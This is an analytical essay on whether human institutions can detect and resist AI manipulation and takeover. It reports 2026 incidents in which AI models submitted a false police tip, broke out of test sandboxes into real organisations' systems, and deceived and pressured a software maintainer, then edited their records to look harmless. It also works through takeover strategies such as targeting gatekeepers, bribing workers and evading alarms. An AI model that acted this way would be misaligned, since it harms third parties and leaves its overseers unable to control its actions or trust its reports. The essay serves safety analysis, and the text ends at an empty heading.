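On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

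The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip and called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

The spam filter stopped the tip without warning anybody. The police didn't explain why the filter caught this tip, so it is hard to say whether it would catch the next one. A more convincing tip might have wasted a detective's time, but the detective might also have tried to contact the witness and found that no such witness existed.

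Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the AI-written tip to the police among cases described as having "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair, since police forces get plenty of useless tips from humans. The attribution is worrying, though, because the police had the tip in their records all along, but only Anthropic could easily have told them that an AI wrote it.

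### Ten runs out of 122

A week after the false tip, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious incident in its own laboratory. It was testing seven models on a cyber security challenge, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 says that AI agents (systems that work through a task on their own) took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from a single agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project.

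The people the agent approached responded much as a sceptic would hope. The project's maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it, even though the agent tried to deceive and pressure them. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but this also failed. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only on an isolated system built for examining dangerous software. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

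AISI also acted quickly once it knew. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run about an hour after the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, and has since begun to add some.

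This is good evidence for the sceptics, because ordinary caution defeated one of the most capable models of the time. It is weaker evidence about other targets, because maintainers are used to distrusting code from strangers and can inspect it line by line. An official deciding which of two agencies should run a programme has nothing as concrete to inspect. AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also couldn't tell when the agent understood that the people were real.

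A more patient attacker came much closer to succeeding. A person or group using the name Jia Tan spent over two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files, and its community made them a maintainer. In early 2024 the attacker added a hidden way into other people's computers. A Microsoft engineer caught it in time that March, because logging in to a machine was taking about half a second too long.

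### Who noticed, and how soon

Two other cases became public that summer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The law firm Lowenstein cites public reports that OpenAI took about a week to trace the activity to its own testing. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic found the three cases in two days and notified the organisations three days later, though it could reach only two of them at first. Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion. In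 August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January.

| Incident | Time before the developer or tester knew | Had those affected noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | about a week | Yes |
| Agents in AISI's test | up to 3 days | Yes, at least the maintainer |
| Claude's false tip | 72 days | No |
| Claude's first three known intrusions | up to about 3 months | No, for the two reached |
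| Claude's January intrusion | about 7 months | Unknown |

Most of the delay was in detecting the incidents. Anthropic could attribute an incident almost immediately once it looked in the right records, but it needed a reason to look. The table probably makes detection seem faster and more reliable than it is, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found.

The warnings also depended heavily on the companies' willingness to search and publish. A developer could have chosen not to search its records, and two of the organisations it had harmed would not have known about it. In this case the system corrected itself fairly well. One company's disclosure led another to search, and after finding the fourth intrusion Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

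Interpreting the incidents took longer than finding them. In July Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, and in their reasoning they often described the real internet as simulated, though Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

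Anthropic then tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real people were at risk. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, but a model's account of its own behaviour had been enough to mislead the company for about six weeks.

Other people were slower to treat the incidents as a warning, or doubted that they were one. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new products. The suspicion is understandable, since AI companies profit from seeming to have powerful technology. But it means that an honest warning from a developer may not convince the people who need to act on it.

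Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information from Anthropic on 10 August, and the company replied two weeks later. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office asked for the company's internal rules on when staff must escalate an incident and tell the government and the people affected. Legislators were still finding out what those rules were months after the earliest intrusions.

### Slow adoption as protection

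Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the best general argument that institutions will keep up. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a capability, turning it into products, and getting organisations to use them. An invention may come suddenly, but organisations adopt it slowly because they have to change how people work. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up clearly in productivity figures, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings to use it well.

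AI adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

Organisations that adopt AI gradually get many chances to find and fix such faults before they hand over anything more important. An AI that took its instructions absurdly literally, for example, would probably fail at small jobs long before anyone put it in charge of a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The debater experiments don't settle this, because they mostly asked participants for opinions on policy, and nobody was much worse off for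 agreeing.

The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. After mistakes that caused limited damage, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed. But the incidents all began in tests or internal work at a developer or a government laboratory, where people use new models first and sometimes with fewer safeguards. None involved a hospital or a bank that had adopted AI too quickly. Slow adoption by other organisations would not stop an AI that causes harm from inside the company that built it.

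Learning from small mistakes also requires the AI to make them where people can see. A misaligned AI that behaved well until it was trusted with an important job would leave its overseers little to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, to be handled by testing and monitoring. They may be right, but Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's, although Mythos 5 wasn't hiding it.

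### A century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that human institutions would not automatically speed up if AI packed a century of technological change into a decade. At that pace, a two-year public inquiry would span twenty years' worth of change, as if it had opened in 1990 and reported in 2010. American and Soviet leaders had thirteen days to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, and they would have had about 31 hours.

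We can apply the same factor of ten to some actual delays:

| Delay | Actual length | Amount of change at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| AISI noticing its agents' behaviour | 3 days | 1 month |
| Philadelphia police learning of the false tip | 81 days | over 2 years |
| Anthropic finding the January intrusion | about 7 months | about 6 years |
| EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | about 33 years |

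Legislators had trouble keeping the AI Act up to date even at the normal pace of change. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models before the law came into force in August 2024. They succeeded, and this is the kind of adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. If 33 years' worth of change had happened in that time, legislators might have had to start again several times.

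Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the factor of ten. If laws, clinical trials and office routines hold back change, society can't change ten times faster than they do. This objection is strong for medicine, because an unapproved drug reaches few patients. It is weaker for software, finance or weapons, where one company or army can change a great deal without waiting for anyone else. In those areas, the old institutions might slow society's response much more than they slow the change itself.

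Institutions can also hurry when they have to. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. Vaccines had usually taken several years to develop, and often more than ten. The speed-up was close to what MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario would require, but it happened because everyone could see people dying and most governments agreed on what they needed. An AI that was quietly acquiring customers and contracts would give institutions no comparable reason to hurry.

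### Why institutions answer to people

A government could notice a problem and identify its cause in time to respond, and still not act in its citizens' interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could make this more likely even if no AI plans to take power.

Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxes, as well as officials and soldiers who will carry out orders. In the United States, income and payroll taxes on individuals provide more than four fifths of federal revenue, so a government that ruined its workforce would soon run out of money.

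People can also refuse to cooperate. On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The security forces had assembled in large numbers but let the march go ahead, whereas an automated police force might have followed its orders.

Suppose AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most jobs. Each company replaces workers because its competitors are doing so. The government comes to depend on taxes from those companies, so it listens to them more and to its citizens less. AI systems also produce much of the news and entertainment through which people might have learned to object. Kulveit and colleagues stress that these changes would reinforce one another. For example, the companies could use their money to influence the law, and the new law could help them replace more people.

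This is a serious problem for the immune-system objection, which assumes that courts and regulators will keep working on the public's behalf. It also leaves very little wrongdoing to expose, because each replacement might be legal and sensible on its own, and the people making the decisions might honestly believe they were improving services.

There are several good replies. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Norway has earned vast oil revenues since the 1970s without its government neglecting its citizens, probably because it was already a solid democracy when the oil was found. A country that wrote strong protections into law before AI replaced most workers might do equally well. People could also own shares in the AI companies, directly or through the state, and live on the income.

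But these examples come from societies that still needed most of their people. Norway's ministries, hospitals and army run on Norwegian labour, and pensioners have working children who care what happens to them. No country has yet tried to do without nearly all of its citizens' work, so nobody knows how long votes and property rights would protect people whose work was no longer needed. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people's bargaining power will shrink as AI improves, so people would do best to secure those protections early. Slow adoption would help a great deal by giving them decades to do so.

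### Auditors by 31 December

In late 2026 the American government and six companies began to set up a new check. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines.

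Each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same by 31 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, also reports a plan for technical controls on risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, due by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls, due by the end of January. The companies also set January dates for board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

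All of this is voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal points out that it has no penalties for missing a date. Trump called it "morally binding". A public promise has some force, because a company that misses the deadline will have to explain itself to customers and journalists, and one that lies about meeting it could face legal trouble. But a company could apparently withdraw if it chose to.

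Outside auditors could help most with noticing harmful behaviour. Anthropic's own search missed its January intrusion. The company found it while gathering records to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, so the prospect of an outside review exposed the incident before the review began. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the investigators wide access to records and lets employees tell them confidential information. An auditor under the accord would need similar terms, because one who saw only a company's written procedures would have had little chance of finding a seven-month-old break-in.

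The auditors' independence is more of a problem, because the companies will choose and presumably pay them. Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Only a few organisations know how to examine advanced AI, and if several of the six companies hire the same one, the problems it tends to miss could go undetected across most of the American industry.

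The timetable is also slightly odd, because the auditors have to be in place a month before the companies' minimum standards are due. They could use that month to learn how the companies work, or even to improve the standards, but they could also use it to approve whatever the companies are already doing.

The accord leaves out many of the organisations where things might go wrong, including Chinese developers. It also doesn't cover AISI, which ran the test in which agents approached members of the public, or the contractor that built the faulty environments for all four of Anthropic's intrusions. If an auditor finds something alarming at one of the six companies, that company's managers will still decide whether to switch the model off, unless a regulator or a court has the power to make them do it.

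## Would an AI have to persuade the public, or only a few people in key posts?

Many important actions need the approval of only one or two people. A systems administrator can give a stranger access to a hospital's records, and a laboratory manager can release a dangerous sample. An AI that needed to persuade only a few such people could achieve its goal even if almost everyone else resisted it, so evidence about how easily the average person is persuaded may be a poor guide to the danger.

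### A thousand gatekeepers

Suppose an AI asks a thousand gatekeepers for access it shouldn't have, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of agreeing. There is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will let it in, even though each is almost certain to refuse.

Organisations can greatly improve these odds by requiring two approvals. In American nuclear missile crews, for example, two officers must both turn their keys. If the two people judge independently, the AI would persuade both one time in a million, and there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that at least one of a thousand such pairs would let it in.

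But if both people do whatever the same AI adviser recommends, the chance returns to 63 per cent. Most real pairs would fall somewhere in between:

| How often the second person agrees, once the first has | Chance that at least one of 1,000 pairs agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (independent) | 0.1% |
| 1 time in 100 | 1% |
| 1 time in 10 | 10% |
| 1 time in 2 | 39% |
| Always (same adviser) | 63% |

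Even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit. If the second person goes along one time in ten, the rule is nearly a hundred times weaker than it looks on paper.

Gatekeepers who refuse can also raise the alarm, as happened in the AI Security Institute's test when somebody publicly challenged the agent. With single approvals, if one refusal in a hundred leads to a report and the first report ends the whole attempt, the AI succeeds only about 9 per cent of the time. I think this is the sceptics' best answer, because it works even if very few of the people who refuse report the attempt.

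These figures all depend on assumptions that could easily fail. The 63 per cent figure is right only if a thousand people could each give the AI what it wants. That is plausible if it wants to rent a server, but very few people can authorise a missile launch. If only ten people have the right password, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Asking each of them a hundred times wouldn't raise it back to 63 per cent, because someone who has refused once is likely to refuse again.

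The 9 per cent figure assumes that the AI picks its targets blindly. But if 995 people in a thousand would never agree and the other five would each agree one time in five, the average chance of agreement is still one in a thousand. An AI that could identify those five would succeed about two times in three, and would be reported first less than 3 per cent of the time. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, an AI did persuade some people much more easily than others, though it is much harder to know in advance who will give way.

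The AI might also send all thousand requests in the same minute. Somebody would almost certainly report it, but it would still have a 63 per cent chance of success, and the report would help only if people could withdraw the access before the AI used it. Reports can also go unheeded. If nine in ten are never read, or go to a manager who asks the AI whether they matter, the AI succeeds before anyone acts about half the time.

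So people's average resistance to persuasion matters less than sceptics tend to suppose. It matters more whether gatekeepers judge independently and whether anyone acts on their complaints.

### Choosing whom to persuade

The essay *slightly super persuasion will do* describes the heads of AI companies as the most obvious first targets. They have reason to expect good things from AI, and their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere. The essay also describes how an AI might back a "portfolio" of ambitious people and give more help to those who make progress. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for one.

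Its author also reports a friend's objection that power resembles an efficient market. Many people compete for it, and they adapt and push back when somebody gains it in a strange new way. OpenAI's history supports this objection. In November 2023 its few board members used their formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

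An AI that won over a chief executive would also need other people to carry out the orders. This is a good defence against outrageous orders, but employees rarely refuse to change supplier or use a new statistical method. An AI might therefore get further by influencing the experts who prepare such decisions, since their bosses seldom check every step.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

In October 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial of this sort of influence, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty professionals analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. All of them practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then tell the board whether to extend or end the service.

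*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices in the analysis that had no right answer. Analysts could measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare how farms changed over time or compare their levels after statistical adjustment. They also had to decide whether to cover only the enrolled farms or the whole membership, and whether to give large farms more weight.

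For each analyst, a coin toss decided which option the assistant would favour on each choice and on the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. The assistant made the best honest case it could for those options, and had instructions to back down if the data clearly contradicted its case.

On the four choices, analysts went with the assistant 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When they had already taken a side and the assistant disagreed, they switched in 60 per cent of cases.

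Its direct effect on the recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But the earlier choices largely determined what the analysts recommended. The board wanted a productivity gain of 3 to 4 per cent, and each choice could move the estimate by several points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. In an exploratory analysis, the coin tosses for the four choices predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

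The analysts showed little sign of having noticed the assistant's influence. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated its arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned it at all. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the assistant's. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six analysts worked out that the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected a coin toss.

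The 15 per cent figure is a little unfair to them. Someone who has to explain why they measured yield per hectare will give the reason rather than say where they heard it. But experts also overlooked outside influences before AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. Experienced estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it.

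The analysts also risked nothing by following the assistant, because both options were defensible. They might have resisted a request to hide a result. They knew the methods but not the subject, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The study is strong evidence that an AI can sway experts on close calls, but much weaker evidence that it can persuade them to accept something plainly wrong. An AI might not need to do that if it could sway enough close calls in the same direction.

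Experts also have a good reason to keep using such assistants. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 6 per cent of the analyses made with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55 per cent of those made without it. However, only 11 people worked without AI, and they had apparently chosen to, so the comparison was not randomised.

In a side test, the researchers told the assistant to favour nothing in particular, but it still chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, according to KIberblick. This is the most worrying result for any rule that requires two approvals, because two analysts who consulted the assistant separately would usually get the same advice. If each followed that advice 86 per cent of the time, independently on each choice, they would agree on all four choices about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent if they tossed coins. A manager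 who saw their matching reports might reasonably but wrongly take one as confirmation of the other.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Gatekeepers can also help an outsider because they want something from it. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses examples from the sixteenth century. He argues against what he considers a simplistic model of takeovers, in which a group must be stronger than everyone else combined before it can conquer them.

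Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's textbook section *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, took several of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

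Kokotajlo thinks their weapons explain only part of this. He attributes the rest to strategic and diplomatic skill, which they used to turn local powers against one another. If he is right, an AI could succeed even if it started with a tiny share of the world's resources and was only somewhat more cunning than its opponents.

Cortés's main allies, the Tlaxcalans, were old enemies of the Aztecs. They fought the Spaniards at first, then joined them, and with other local peoples supplied tens of thousands of soldiers for the siege of Tenochtitlán. Many historians now describe the city's fall as partly the allies' own victory. Cortés hardly had to persuade these allies that the Aztecs were a menace, but they misjudged what would follow. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* records that he claimed the whole region and asserted Spanish authority over the groups that had helped him.

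The main objection to Kokotajlo, found in the same textbook, is that smallpox killed thousands of people in the city and mattered as much to the victory as military resources and strategy. He replies that disease didn't help Afonso, and that the Spaniards would have been vastly outnumbered even if nine tenths of the Aztecs had died. Critics answer that a society which loses so many people also loses its chain of command, and that Afonso captured ports rather than empires. The second point seems right to me, and it leaves two conquests of empires, both during a catastrophe. (The Incas had also just fought a civil war.) Kokotajlo has since read more history and says his overall opinion hasn't changed.

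He also chose only conquests that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. An AI would also start out on computers belonging to other people, who could switch it off, whereas the Aztecs had no such power over Cortés. The conquests show that a small group can sometimes win through allies, but we can't use them to estimate how often an AI would.

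The Spanish conquest of Mexico suggests that a warning may not be enough to stop a takeover. The Aztecs had known about the Spaniards for over a year when they drove them out of Tenochtitlán in June 1520, killing hundreds. The calculation about someone raising the alarm holds only if exposure ends the attempt. The Spanish attempt continued because the Tlaxcalans still wanted the Aztecs beaten and took in the survivors. An AI that many companies or governments found useful might survive exposure in the same way.

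### Payment and delegated authority

At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company faced an army many times the size of his own. He had secretly promised the throne of Bengal to one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the fighting. Clive won and Mir Jafar took the throne, but the Company replaced him three years later.

Linch considers superhuman persuasion important to many of the earliest ways an AI might take over, but excludes crude bribes and threats from the definition. This exclusion makes sense for studying persuasion, but it leaves out some of the easiest ways to get help. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support workers abroad to copy customers' details. Epistemic vigilance didn't help because the criminals had no need to fool the workers.

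Coinbase's monitoring had caught some of them months earlier, and the company had fired them. It realised the cases were part of one campaign only after the criminals demanded money. An AI could split a job even more finely. One person might rent a building and another install the computers, and neither would have anything suspicious to report. The AI would still need money, and payments leave records that a bank or an investigator can follow.

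People may also give an AI authority because it does good work, without the AI having to argue for it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote in 2025, predicts that most people will at first be reluctant to let AI systems buy things without oversight, but that automatic approval of small purchases will become normal as the systems earn trust.

Programmers already appear to accept some AI-written code with little human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 software changes that AI agents had written and project owners had accepted in May and early June 2026. In 44 per cent of cases, the project's records showed no human reviewer. Somebody may have read the code without recording it, and many of the projects were probably unimportant. But the median change by Claude Code was accepted after 25 minutes, which left little time for a second person to review it.

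An agent with this kind of freedom can favour somebody's interests without convincing anyone. *The Quiet Bundling* describes 750 runs in which Claude and OpenAI's Codex wrote programs that needed an AI service. When free to choose, Claude used Anthropic's service more than 80 per cent of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's essentially always. This may simply reflect familiarity. When the researchers supplied invented figures showing that the rival service was better, Codex mostly switched. The AI was the gatekeeper, so somebody who wanted the contract would have had to persuade only the AI.

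These routes considerably weaken the sceptics' fourth premise, that an AI seeking great influence through people would have to get past all of society's defences. Bribing a worker bypasses individual judgement, and a trusted AI agent may face no check at all. The sceptics can still point out that people have kept the largest decisions for themselves. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

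The same division of labour appears in everyday work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. This division may not be safe, because the analysts in the farming study had the last word on what to recommend, yet the coin tosses about how to do the analysis predicted most of what they said.

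## Can AI strengthen these defences, and what can go wrong?

Sceptics can point out that the people an AI tries to influence will have AI too. A voter could ask an assistant whether an argument is sound, and an official could use a second system to check what the first left out. This is probably the best current version of the immune-system objection, because it doesn't require people to keep up with a superhuman AI on their own.

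### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that AI could also strengthen society's defences. In the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030 and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they were, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He argues that if the best AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-best AI can put virus sensors and air filters in our buildings.

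Such defences are useless if nobody wants them, so Buterin considers the possibility that an AI convinces a critical mass of people that they don't need to protect themselves and that anyone who tries is a criminal. He thinks a more fragmented internet would help, because no single system could dominate what everyone reads. He also wants people to have a personal AI that runs on their device and acts in their interest. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already scans messages on users' phones. If people had better tools of this kind, a superhuman persuader would face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf".

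He admits that giving everyone such an analyser would be very hard in the time the scenario allows. But he thinks it might be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the key decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs. Starting with them is sensible, since an AI may need only a few people's approval. The choice of analyser then becomes extremely important, because the analysts in Anthropic's farming study were also experts, and they mostly followed an assistant whose preferences were set by a coin toss.

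Buterin accepts that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread, and distrusts plans to build a single well-behaved leader. But spreading capable AI also gives more people a capable tool for manipulation. He also prefers AI that runs on the user's own device. A model that fits on a phone is private and hard for a distant company to tamper with, but it will usually be much weaker than one that needs a data centre.

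### Could an assistant recognise manipulation?

In 2021, Paul Christiano, who had helped describe the obfuscated arguments problem, debated this with the computer engineer Wei Dai in the comments on Christiano's story about AI going wrong. Christiano imagined a future in which people ignore messages from strangers, and automated systems read most other messages first and report the intended effect of each. Senders would often have to pay a deposit or accept legal liability, so they would lose something if an attack failed.

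Christiano's main argument was that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. An attacker chooses a message because it predicts the message will lead the reader into a mistake. An equally capable defender can make the same prediction and warn the reader.

Dai raised a subtler attack, in which an AI imitates a normal conversation about ethics, perhaps over a very long period, and always steers towards some conclusion X. The AI makes no threats and says nothing that anyone can prove false. Dai asked how the assistant would tell it apart from a sincere friend.

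Christiano replied that the attack would leave a pattern. Suppose the AI thinks of five things a sincere person might say and sends the one that most favours X. If sincere messages push for and against X equally, and their effects follow a bell curve, the message the AI sends pushes towards X by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. A sincere person's messages would average that much in fewer than one in 5,000 ten-message conversations, so the defender would soon become suspicious.

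But the defender never sees the four messages the AI didn't send. If X is true, a sincere person's messages might lean towards it just as strongly. Christiano acknowledged this difficulty, which resembles that of the judge who doesn't know how many investigations the prosecutor ran. He thought it arose only when the right answer depended on things that other people knew but the user and the assistant didn't. He hoped people could put off the hardest moral questions until the most dangerous period was over.

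Dai also saw a danger in filters that worked too well. A filter that could predict what someone would normally say might flag them as compromised when they had sincerely changed their mind. People would learn to avoid saying anything surprising, and the filters' predictions would start to determine which moral ideas could spread. Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effect on the reader, without guessing whether the sender was compromised. He thought the problem wasn't particularly hard in principle, but might still be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

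For this to work, the assistant has to be honest with its user and about as capable as the attacker, and the people who make important decisions have to use it. It also has to make different mistakes from the attacker, because if both fail in the same ways, the user is little better off than with no assistant.

### Warnings during a conversation

Recent experiments suggest that good warnings can greatly reduce a manipulative chatbot's influence. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, this group also saw a tag on each manipulative reply and could click to see the tactic and the aim behind it. The warnings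 cut the shift in people's beliefs by 78 per cent.

However, the warning system had access to the chatbot's plan. The chatbot chose a tactic and an aim before each reply, and the system passed these on to the user. When Smith and colleagues asked an AI to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers agreed with those of two human readers barely more than chance would predict. The two readers agreed with each other only moderately. People can evidently resist manipulation when they are given an accurate description of it, but a real defender would have to produce that description without seeing the attacker's plan.

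In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that worked only from the chat's text. A cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the detector found flattery, a sales pitch or another manipulative pattern. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation. Those who saw the warnings followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations less often, but the benefit was no longer clear when participants had to type a response to each warning before continuing. Four fifths of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so the warnings seem to have made people more cautious without making them better at spotting manipulation.

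False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. In the group that benefited, the detector missed about 13 per cent of the planned manipulations and flagged about 23 per cent of the other replies. The researchers had planned manipulation in 10 of every 28 replies. If it occurred in only one reply in a hundred, the same error rates would produce about 2,200 false alarms and 87 correct ones in 10,000 replies, and most people would presumably turn the detector off.

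Lawmakers have mostly chosen a simpler warning. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. A prominent AI label made no meaningful difference to how much the chatbot persuaded them, probably because at least 98 per cent of people in every group realised that it was an AI. A longer notice, which also quoted the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and to hide that goal, roughly halved the effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that labels on written messages also made no significant difference to how much the messages persuaded 1,601 Americans, although nearly all of those who saw a label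 believed it.

| Protection | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Shift in opinion, points | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| AI label plus instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Shift in opinion, points | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Warnings based on the chatbot's plan (Smith and colleagues) | Shift in belief, points | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Warnings based on the text (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Followed the manipulative recommendation | 71.7% | 53.7% |

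Requiring the longer notice is promising for political campaigns, which know what they have told their chatbots to do. It would do little against a misaligned AI, because the developer wouldn't know the AI's real aim and so couldn't disclose it.

Warnings also seem weaker against flattery than against argument. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Those who saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less than the others did, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

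### Inoculation

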